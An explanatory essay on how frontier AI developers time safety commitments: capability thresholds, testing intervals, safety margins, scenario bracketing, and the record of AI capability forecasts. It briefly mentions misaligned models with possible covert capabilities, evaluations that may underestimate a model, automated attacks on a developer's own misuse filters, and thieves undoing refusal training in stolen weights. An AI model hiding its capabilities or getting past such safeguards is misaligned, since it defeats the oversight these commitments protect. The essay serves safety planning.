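# Bracketing scenarios instead of point forecasts in frontier AI safety commitments

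## What does it mean to bracket a forecast in an AI safety commitment?

A frontier AI safety commitment is a promise by a company that builds the most capable AI models to have certain protections ready before its models become dangerous. The protections can take months or years to prepare, and nobody knows how capable the next model will be, so the promise depends on a forecast even if the company never writes one down. The company can plan on a single best guess, or it can bracket the forecast, which means laying out scenarios from slow progress to fast and choosing a plan that would work in all of them.

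Governments have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts advised on, describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

### The parts of a commitment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any current model can do. A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing software and answering chemistry questions, unlike a program that only plays chess. Developers make a frontier model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

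Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this adjusting takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take a machine performing a billion billion operations a second a little over three years. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so developers also use effective compute, which counts a gain in efficiency as if it were extra computing. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency as a ninefold effective scaleup in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Compute is a convenient proxy for danger because a developer can count it before running any test. But in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for lawmakers, Anthropic warns that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time.

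A scaling policy is a company's published framework that ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Anthropic published its own in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that the number more than doubled during 2025. The policies differ a good deal. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight.

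Most of these policies are built from if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. For instance, if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way of getting that help from it. Much of the rule's appeal is that it contains no date, so people can sign it whether they expect such a model next year or never. But developers reintroduce a date when they start to plan. Carnegie's illustration of the planning step begins with a point forecast: "We expect AI models with the tripwire capabilities in N years".

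The "if" half of the rule is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer needs stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The "then" half is the set of safeguards. For this threshold, Anthropic lists classifiers (programs that screen the model's use for dangerous content), special access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls.

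A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) roughly follows this structure. Its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report then lists the argument's limitations, the first of which is that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

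### Four uncertain quantities

A commitment may depend on four quantities: when a model will reach a threshold, how capable a model already is, how fast capability grows between tests, and how long safeguards take to prepare. A developer can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

When people talk about AI forecasts, they usually mean the date of reaching a threshold. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a list of safety goals with target dates, Anthropic calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. This wording is neither a point forecast nor a bracket, because it gives an earliest date but no central estimate or latest date.

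A test can underestimate what a model can already do if the effort to draw out its full ability, called elicitation, falls short. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought a substantial underestimate unlikely. Stronger models have made this judgement harder. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out "is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

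Growth between tests matters because a model that passed in January may have a much stronger successor by June. Suppose that effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, and that a developer tests every six months. Effective compute then grows threefold between tests. If progress doubles in speed, so that two years of growth happen in one, it grows 81-fold a year and ninefold between tests. A developer can leave a buffer below the threshold to allow for this growth, but it has to guess the speed of progress to size the buffer. The growth also may not be smooth. Anthropic lists sudden change with scale among the limitations of its risk argument.

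The lead time is the time a developer needs to prepare a safeguard after deciding to do so, and estimates of it have erred in both directions. In February 2026, Anthropic set a target of January 1, 2027 for building an in-house method of defeating its own misuse filters that would match or beat everyone in its public bounty programme. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" and cautioned that progress on a research problem may be hard to predict. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic also postponed the first phase of its long-range security projects from May 15 to September 30, 2026, because it preferred to spend the resources on a general hardening of its systems. The target for that hardening is July 1, 2027, and was already in the May 2026 version of the roadmap, so the lead time is more than a year. The target also falls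 some months after early 2027, when Anthropic considers automated research plausible.

A developer whose safeguards are late can still keep an if-then promise by waiting. Anthropic recently did something similar. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

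### When should a twelve-month job begin?

An example makes the terms for describing uncertainty easier to tell apart. A developer expects a future model to reach a threshold at which its weights must be protected from theft, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Strengthening the company's security takes twelve months, so the developer must decide when to start. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies writing a policy, includes a security roadmap that would answer this sort of question by projecting when the company will reach given levels of security, in line with expected advances in capability. The numbers below are invented.

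A point forecast is a single best guess, without a range. Suppose a developer's best guess is that a model will reach the threshold in 24 months, and the preparations the developer has promised to finish by then take 12 months. The developer therefore starts preparing in month 12. If the model arrives in month 18 instead, the developer must hold it back for six months or break the promise, and could not have told from the forecast how likely that was.

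A probability distribution assigns probabilities across all the possible dates. The developer might give a 10 percent chance that the crossing comes by month 14, 50 percent by month 24 and 90 percent by month 48. The best guess is still month 24, but the developer can now see that a start in month 12 has an even chance of being late.

An interval is a range within such a distribution. The range from month 14 to month 48 holds 80 percent of the probability, with 10 percent on each side. Forecasters often call this a confidence interval. Statisticians use the term more strictly, for a range computed from data by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated uses. In either sense, the percentage is part of the claim, and one can test it only over many forecasts because a single miss proves little. Of a hundred good 80 percent intervals, about eighty should contain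 the outcome.

A scenario is an internally consistent description of how events could go, with or without a probability. In a fast scenario, AI systems take over much of the developer's own research and a model reaches the threshold in month 14. In a middle one, progress keeps its present pace and the crossing comes in month 24. In a slow one, new training methods disappoint and the crossing comes in month 48. A scenario also links each crossing date to a lead time, which separate intervals for the two would not do. The AI systems that bring the threshold forward may also shorten the work on safeguards. For example, Anthropic built an automated system to attack its own filters, and it matched or beat the best human findings in 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounty programme had taken weeks to months. Other work, such as the physical protection of data centers, may not speed up.

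A bracket is a set of scenarios, from low to high, that the developer chooses to enclose the outcomes its plan must survive. "High" refers to capability, so on the calendar the high end is the earliest date. With the three scenarios above and a lead time of twelve months, the developer has to begin in month 2. If the lead time is uncertain as well, the latest safe start looks like this:

| A model reaches the threshold in | Hardening takes 9 months | Hardening takes 12 months | Hardening takes 18 months |
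|---|---|---|---|
| Month 14 (fast) | Month 5 | Month 2 | Four months ago |
| Month 24 (middle) | Month 15 | Month 12 | Month 6 |
| Month 48 (slow) | Month 39 | Month 36 | Month 30 |

In the top right corner, no start date works, so a plan that covers this combination needs a second element, most obviously a readiness to delay the model for at least four months.

To use a bracket, the developer has to find the fast scenario credible enough to prepare for, but it does not have to settle whether the probability is 5 percent or 20, which well-informed people may never agree on. The bracket here happens to have the same edges as the 80 percent interval, but the developer is not claiming an 80 percent chance that the truth falls inside it. Choosing the edges still takes a rough judgement of likelihood. Somebody decided that month 14 belongs in the plan and month 3 does not, and the bracket deserves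 little trust if its author gives no reason for that choice.

The worst case is the most harmful outcome anyone can describe, however unlikely. In the example, an existing model crossed the threshold some time ago, the tests missed it, and thieves already have the weights. No start date would have been early enough to prevent this, and the only plan that would have worked was never to train the model. A bracket can guide a decision only if its upper end stops short of the worst case. The Carnegie Endowment observes that developers will probably never be able to fully rule out that a given model has a dangerous capability, so a developer that always planned for the worst case would have to apply every safeguard to every model, including the harmless ones.

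Developers and their critics disagree about how much latitude a commitment should leave, including whether it should use a best guess or a range. A best guess is simple, and outsiders can check it. Anthropic's roadmap has dates, so anyone can see which goal was met early and which one slipped. Regulators also like commitments they can check, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers. But the best guess of month 24 hid an even chance of being late. A range shows the uncertainty but may be too loose to bind the developer. A developer that promises to be ready for a crossing "between month 14 and month 48" could start preparing in month 2 or in month 36 and claim either way to have kept its promise.

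Anthropic's policy has already drawn this kind of complaint. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next capability level. The version in force since July 2026 recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail on the tests and mitigations that future models will need. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the latitude this leaves: "They decide what is a good argument." He was objecting to discretion in general, but a range is open to the same abuse unless the developer writes down in advance which scenario sets the date. If the developer writes "Hardening begins by month 2, because a crossing in month 14 is credible," an outsider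 can check in month 3 whether hardening has begun.

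## If test results trigger the safeguards, why is a forecast needed?

An if-then commitment contains no date, and the developer acts on test results, which do not depend on anyone's forecast. People who disagree about the pace of AI can therefore sign the same commitment. Holden Karnofsky made this the first argument for such commitments in his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A signatory who expects fast progress thinks the commitment will bring strong safeguards soon, and one who expects slow progress thinks it will require little beyond running some tests.

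Karnofsky has a stake in the idea, since he helped develop it in 2023 and his spouse is the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt it. But his argument is still a good one. The idea also gives evaluators a definite question to answer, whether a model is close to the "tripwire", Karnofsky's word for a capability threshold. And a developer whose models stay far from the tripwire doesn't pay for safeguards those models don't need.

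A developer that signs the commitment still has to decide how often to test its models and which result should start work on the safeguards. Both decisions depend on how fast models improve.

### Slow tests and slow safeguards

A developer would not need a forecast if it could test its models continuously and switch on a safeguard as soon as a test came out positive. It could then set the trigger exactly at the point where danger begins.

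Karnofsky describes an ideal test, which nobody can run, that would give people without expertise some basic equipment and the AI model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Evaluators can run safer versions, such as laboratory work with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but these are expensive and take a long time. Developers therefore rely mostly on quicker tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology, which are easier for the model than the task that matters. They run these tests at intervals, so a model may pass a threshold the week after one.

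Safeguards also take a long time to develop. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next level of safeguards before the models that would require them arrived. For some safeguards, nobody can confidently estimate how long development will take. In 2024, researchers did not know how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without also refusing nearly everything else, and Karnofsky saw no guarantee that they would solve this by any particular date.

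He addresses the problem with a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the tripwire is near, before the model has clearly reached it. But what counts as "near" depends on the expected speed of progress. Someone who expects fast progress will want the trigger much further from the danger point than someone who expects slow progress. The two signatories could set aside their disagreement about speed when they signed, but they will have it again when they choose the trigger.

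### How far below the danger point must the trigger sit?

A short calculation gives the size of the buffer, or safety margin. Let D be the effective compute at which a model would have the dangerous ability, and let B be the lower level at which the developer starts to prepare. The worst time for a test is just before the model reaches B, because the result is negative and the developer carries on. One testing interval later, the next test is positive and the developer starts work on the safeguards, which are ready one lead time after that.

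Call the testing interval plus the lead time T, in years, and suppose that effective compute grows by a factor g per year. By the time the safeguards are ready, the developer's best model has grown from B to B × g^T. The safeguards are in time only if this is no greater than D, which gives

D / B ≥ g^T

So the trigger must be set at least a factor of g^T below the danger point. If the tests take a month to run, T must also include that month.

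The rates in Anthropic's example, 9x a year at baseline and 81x at doubled progress, are illustrative, not measured. With a three-month testing interval and a three-month lead time, T is half a year, and the margin is 3x at baseline and 9x at the doubled pace. If the lead time is instead the twelve months of security work from the earlier example, T is fifteen months, and the margin is 9^1.25, or about 16x, at baseline and 81^1.25, or 243x, at the doubled pace.

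A third rate falls between these two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains a rough estimate that effective compute at the frontier grew about 35x a year on average from 2018 to 2024. This is the product of 4.2x from more computing, 2.8x from better algorithms and an informally guessed 3x from improvements made after the main training run.

| Growth in effective compute | Margin if T is 6 months | Margin if T is 15 months | Time to grow 4x | Time to grow 6x |
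|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x a year | 3x | 16x | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 35x a year | 5.9x | 85x | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 81x a year | 9x | 243x | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

Doubling the pace of progress squares the margin. When T is short, a developer that is unsure whether it needs a margin of 3x or 9x can simply use 9x. At fifteen months, the same uncertainty about pace gives margins from 16x to 243x. A developer can therefore gain as much by shortening T as by forecasting better. If it had already built the safeguard, so that T was only the three months between tests, the two margins would be 1.7x and 3x.

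A wrong guess about the pace of progress can make the safeguards late or early. If the developer with T of fifteen months sets a 16x margin and the pace then doubles, its model uses up the margin in seven and a half months, and the safeguards arrive seven and a half months late. If it sets a 243x margin and the pace stays at the baseline, the model takes thirty months to reach the danger point, and the safeguards are ready fifteen months early. For security work, being early mostly costs money and staff time. Misuse filters also block some legitimate biology questions, so users are affected too if the developer switches the filters on as soon as they are ready.

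The faster rate is a realistic possibility. In November, AP (2026) reported that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had unusual access to the company, but the public can check little of the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain. The finding also compares Anthropic's pace with that of a year earlier, whereas Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with progress without significant help from AI. Still, a developer that plans only for the baseline rate would now need to give a reason.

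### Earlier tripwires and pauses

Someone who wants to keep forecasts out of the commitment altogether could reasonably reply that the developer should add an earlier tripwire, and start preparing when a model shows some milder ability that normally comes first. Anthropic has done this at least twice. In its 2023 policy, it promised to define the tests for its fourth safety level before it first trained a model at the third. In the 2025 version, it set a checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its next security standard by the time a model reached that checkpoint.

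A checkpoint is better than a calendar date because faster progress brings both the checkpoint and the danger forward. But a checkpoint is only another trigger, so the distance from it to the threshold still has to exceed g^T. The developer therefore needs to estimate how much models could improve while it prepares, though it no longer needs to predict the year in which a dangerous model will arrive. This smaller forecast is probably easier to make, at least when T is short.

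The other reply is to halt training when a test comes out positive. Growth then stops as well, so the lead time drops out of T, and the margin has to cover only the gap between tests and the time needed to run them. But the developer must then pause until its safeguards are ready, and the length of the pause again depends on the growth rate. Suppose the margin is 6x, T is fifteen months, and the developer keeps training until its model reaches the edge of danger. At 9x a year, the model gets there after 9.8 months, so the developer must wait about five months for its safeguards. At 81x a year, the wait is about ten months.

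### Intervals and buffers in the published policies

Anthropic's first policy combined a numerical margin with a promise to pause. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed to design the tests to trigger 6x below the level of concern.

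The margin was larger than the testing step so that training could safely continue while evaluators worked. A model that just misses the trigger at one test may be 4x past it by the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the danger point. At a growth rate of 9x a year, that factor lasts about two months, and at 81x about one. This is enough time to run tests but far too little to build the safeguards, so Anthropic relied on the pause. If a test triggered and the security measures for the next level were not in place, the company would stop training and analyse the risk. If the model was close to the next level, the company would not resume training until the measures were ready.

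Anthropic also planned for tests that triggered the safeguards too early or too late. If its analysis showed that a test had triggered them too early, with a margin of more than 6x, the company could write new tests and continue. If the model had already passed the danger point during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and then consider deleting them.

The policy also called for Anthropic to predict a model's capabilities before each training run, including the likelihood that it would reach the next safety level. These predictions were meant to inform executives and the board, and were not binding.

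In October 2024 Anthropic loosened the scheme. It kept the 4x step but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. A shorter interval reduces T but may also produce worse tests. Anthropic also dropped the 6x margin, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine its exact size. It instead required informal estimates of how much further training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next round of tests. Evaluators now made a new judgement each time, which replaced a number that outsiders could see.

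One can check the new schedule against Anthropic's own estimate of 35x growth a year. The policy defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model, which has finished only the first and largest stage of training. The 3x a year from later improvements would therefore not count, leaving growth of about 12x a year. At that rate a 4x increase takes almost seven months, so the six-month limit would trigger testing first. Anthropic wanted to finish testing within about another month. Over those seven months, total growth at 35x a year is about 8x, which is more than the 6x margin it had just abandoned. To allow earlier action, the policy let Anthropic's responsible scaling officer order a full assessment at any time, and hold further training to less than a 4x increase if a model was only just below a threshold.

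In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google similarly aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The tests should give a positive result before a model came within 6x of effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability. Because this margin only equals the interval between tests, a model that narrowly escapes detection at one test could be at the threshold by the next, with no time left even to run the tests. If safeguards were not ready, Google would pause further development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

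Google did not say what growth rate its policy assumed, and Anthropic gave none alongside its 2023 figures. A rate can't be worked out from "4x or three months", because the 4x covers pretraining and the three months covers what happens after it. Anthropic's later policy includes an explicit rate, 35x, but the company used it to define a different threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and not to set the testing schedule. Whether the companies' steps and margins are adequate depends on a growth rate, and neither company published one that would let a reader judge them.

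Google then removed the numbers from its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) promised to test its most powerful models "regularly", and said it might test more often or move the trigger if the rate of progress suggested that the margin was no longer adequate. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties a full assessment to the first external release of a new frontier model, or to a later version with a material increase in capability. The company sets its triggers "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite schedules published risk reports every three to six months.

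Flexibility has some merit here, since a fixed 6x margin would be too small if progress doubled and T were long. But Google still has to decide whether progress has outrun its margin, without a published number that anyone could hold it to. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' response to a US government request for comments, called the early frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI underspecified and insufficiently conservative. The later texts specify less about margins than those early frameworks did.

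### Gains that effective compute misses

The calculation above also assumes that the developer can measure the growth it is trying to stay ahead of. Effective compute is a reasonable gauge of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but a poor guide to later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the usual measure of pretraining does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Models learn to write code and solve science problems during that stage. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested tracking effective compute with this kind of pretraining measure.

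Suppose a developer finishes pretraining a model and finds it 8x below the danger point. The developer then spends five months training it with reinforcement learning on laboratory problems, and the model becomes much better at finding out why an experiment failed. The pretraining figure has not changed, so a rule that requires new tests only after a 4x increase in that figure would not require any.

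Both companies added a calendar clock for this reason. Anthropic explained in 2025 that it counted months because it did not yet have a metric for improvements after pretraining. But using a clock also assumes steady growth, with six months of such work yielding about the same improvement whenever they occur. At Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year, six months yield an improvement of about 1.7x. If the true rate rose to 9x a year, they would yield 3x, but the clock would still go off after six months.

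This part of progress may well be the part that has sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these caused the speedup, but it makes estimating g from pretraining alone risky.

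Other people can also keep improving a model after the developer's last test. A thief who has the weights can fine-tune them, and a customer can connect the model to new tools. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by counting a model as dangerous if extra training and tools worth less than 1 percent of its training cost would make it dangerous. In 2025 the company instead left some margin for advances in the months after testing, and admitted that estimating them was very difficult.

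Even a perfect measure of general ability would leave the position of D uncertain, because a dangerous ability can appear abruptly while general ability rises smoothly. For example, if a weapons protocol has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, completes the protocol in about 3 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step it succeeds in 35 percent of attempts, and at 95 percent in 60 percent. An evaluator who scored only complete attempts would see almost no success until late, and might set the trigger far too close to the danger point. Quick, inexpensive tests of individual steps would reveal the improvement much earlier, although the evaluator would still have to guess which steps will hold the model back.

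## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

A developer that bases its safety margin on how fast it expects its models to improve needs that forecast to be roughly right. Since 2021, forecasters have made enough dated predictions about AI that others can check their accuracy. Most of those who predicted benchmark scores guessed too low, and the actual scores were often above their ranges. But some well-informed people have expected faster progress than occurred.

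Forecasting works fairly well on many other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### How to score a range

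A forecaster can get the central guess wrong and the range right. Suppose someone predicts that the best model will score 50 percent on a test next year, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 75. A score of 70 would be 20 points above the central guess but within the range, while a score of 80 would be outside the range too. A developer that had prepared for the whole range would be ready for a score of 70 but not 80, and one that had prepared only for 50 would be ready for neither.

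The simplest check on ranges is coverage, the share of them that contain the outcome. A forecaster whose 90 percent ranges contain the outcome only 60 times in 100 is overconfident. *QuantSightBench* (2026) applies this check to AI models' forecasts and reports that the models are systematically overconfident. But coverage is easy to game. A forecaster could hit the 90 percent target with useless forecasts by giving a range of 0 to 100 percent nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow range the tenth time.

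The interval score prevents this by penalising width as well as misses. Gneiting and Raftery described it in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007). For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, or zero if the outcome is inside)

A lower score is better. For a 90 percent range, α is 0.1, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 20 times as much to the score as a point of width. In the example, the range from 30 to 75 scores 45 if the model gets 70 percent, and 45 + 20 × 5 = 145 if it gets 80 percent.

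The factor of 20 makes honesty the best strategy. Raising the upper end by one point always adds one point of width, but it cuts the penalty by 20 points if the outcome is higher still. This is worthwhile if the chance of a higher outcome is above 1 in 20, so the forecaster does best on average by leaving a 5 percent chance beyond each end. For quantities that grow by multiples, it makes sense to score the logarithms, because otherwise an error of a factor of two adds far more to the penalty at 100 hours than at one.

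Errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated, which makes accuracy scores less informative. A new training method can improve results on ten benchmarks at once, so ten wrong forecasts in one year may have a single cause.

### Tournaments and expert panels

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, organised forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the central forecast for June 2022 was about 13 percent, and the best model got about 50 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt as saying that true performance fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", so the forecast range failed as well as the central estimate. On a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering, the best result was slightly below the forecast, at about 67 percent compared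 with about 70. By the second year machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments, still underestimated progress.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. On four AI questions, participants had given these probabilities to what then happened:

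| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters gave the four events an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. Events with a probability of 10 percent should happen about one time in ten, but all four happened, and in each case progress was faster than forecast. The four are weaker evidence than four independent misses because they are closely related: all of them resulted from better language models. But a developer that had used the superforecasters' numbers to drop every scenario below 10 percent from its plan would have been unprepared for three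 of the four.

The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. They therefore did not underrate technology in general, and a blanket correction for expert caution could easily make a forecast worse.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that simple methods benefited from questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. Still, a company relying on expert judgement should at least compare it with a trend line. It also can't use the results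 to decide whose long-term fears to trust, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The panel, known as LEAP, started in summer 2025 and has had little time to build a record. In June 2026, for the eighth wave, the panelists updated a first-wave forecast for the first time, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They also predicted near-term results on METR's time-horizon benchmark, and outsiders will be able to score those predictions.

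The panel has also forecast AI's skill at forecasting. The wave published in February 2026 asked when AI would beat superforecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to calling the superforecasters' answers "bullish". *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) recounts the institute's July announcement that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on the benchmark. Parity here means a statistical tie, so the survey's question remains open. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

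### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI capability is METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a human expert needs for it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and security tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

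Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon does not measure how long an agent can work alone, and an agent's success rate can differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

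METR's March 2025 plot showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for models since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. Much of this revision came from changing the tasks, since both estimates used mostly the same models.

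These figures allow a simple forecasting test. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year.

| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Range, using METR's interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 17 to 25 hours |
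| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 26 to 57 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | METR gave no interval |

METR published new measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, the forecast from the seven-month trend was too low by half, and its range did not include the measured value. The forecast from the trend since 2023 was nearly right, and the one from the trend since 2024 was more than double the measured value. The comparison is rough because METR had again changed its task suite, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks.

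The ranges in the table are also too narrow, because they leave out uncertainty about the starting point. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Combining the extremes of that interval with those of the seven-month trend gives a range of 9 to 58 hours, which does contain 40. But the choice of trend mattered more than the uncertainty within the intervals. In January a forecaster had to decide whether the speedup since 2024 was real, and METR's confidence intervals do not reflect that uncertainty, because they come from resampling tasks and runs.

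### Did better data narrow the range?

Doubling the number of long tasks narrowed the interval around METR's time-horizon estimate for some models. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval went from 11.5 times the bottom to 4.3 times. For GPT-5, the ratio stayed at about 4, while the estimate itself rose by 55 percent. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

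Newer models then became too capable for the tests to measure precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, the few remaining tasks determine where the curve falls, and small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older ones less. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

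Outside analysts have found METR's estimated growth rate more robust than its time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the times humans take on tasks and for failed human attempts, and doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, this would shift the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by more than four months.

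A steady doubling time also does not determine the shape of the growth curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months if growth is exponential, with a 95 percent range of 3.7 to 5.1. But the data fit other growth curves too, and the paper notes that its ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the time humans take on each task as known. Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth can look alike for two years but imply very different dates for reaching a one-month time horizon.

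In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She deliberately set this forecast somewhat above the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

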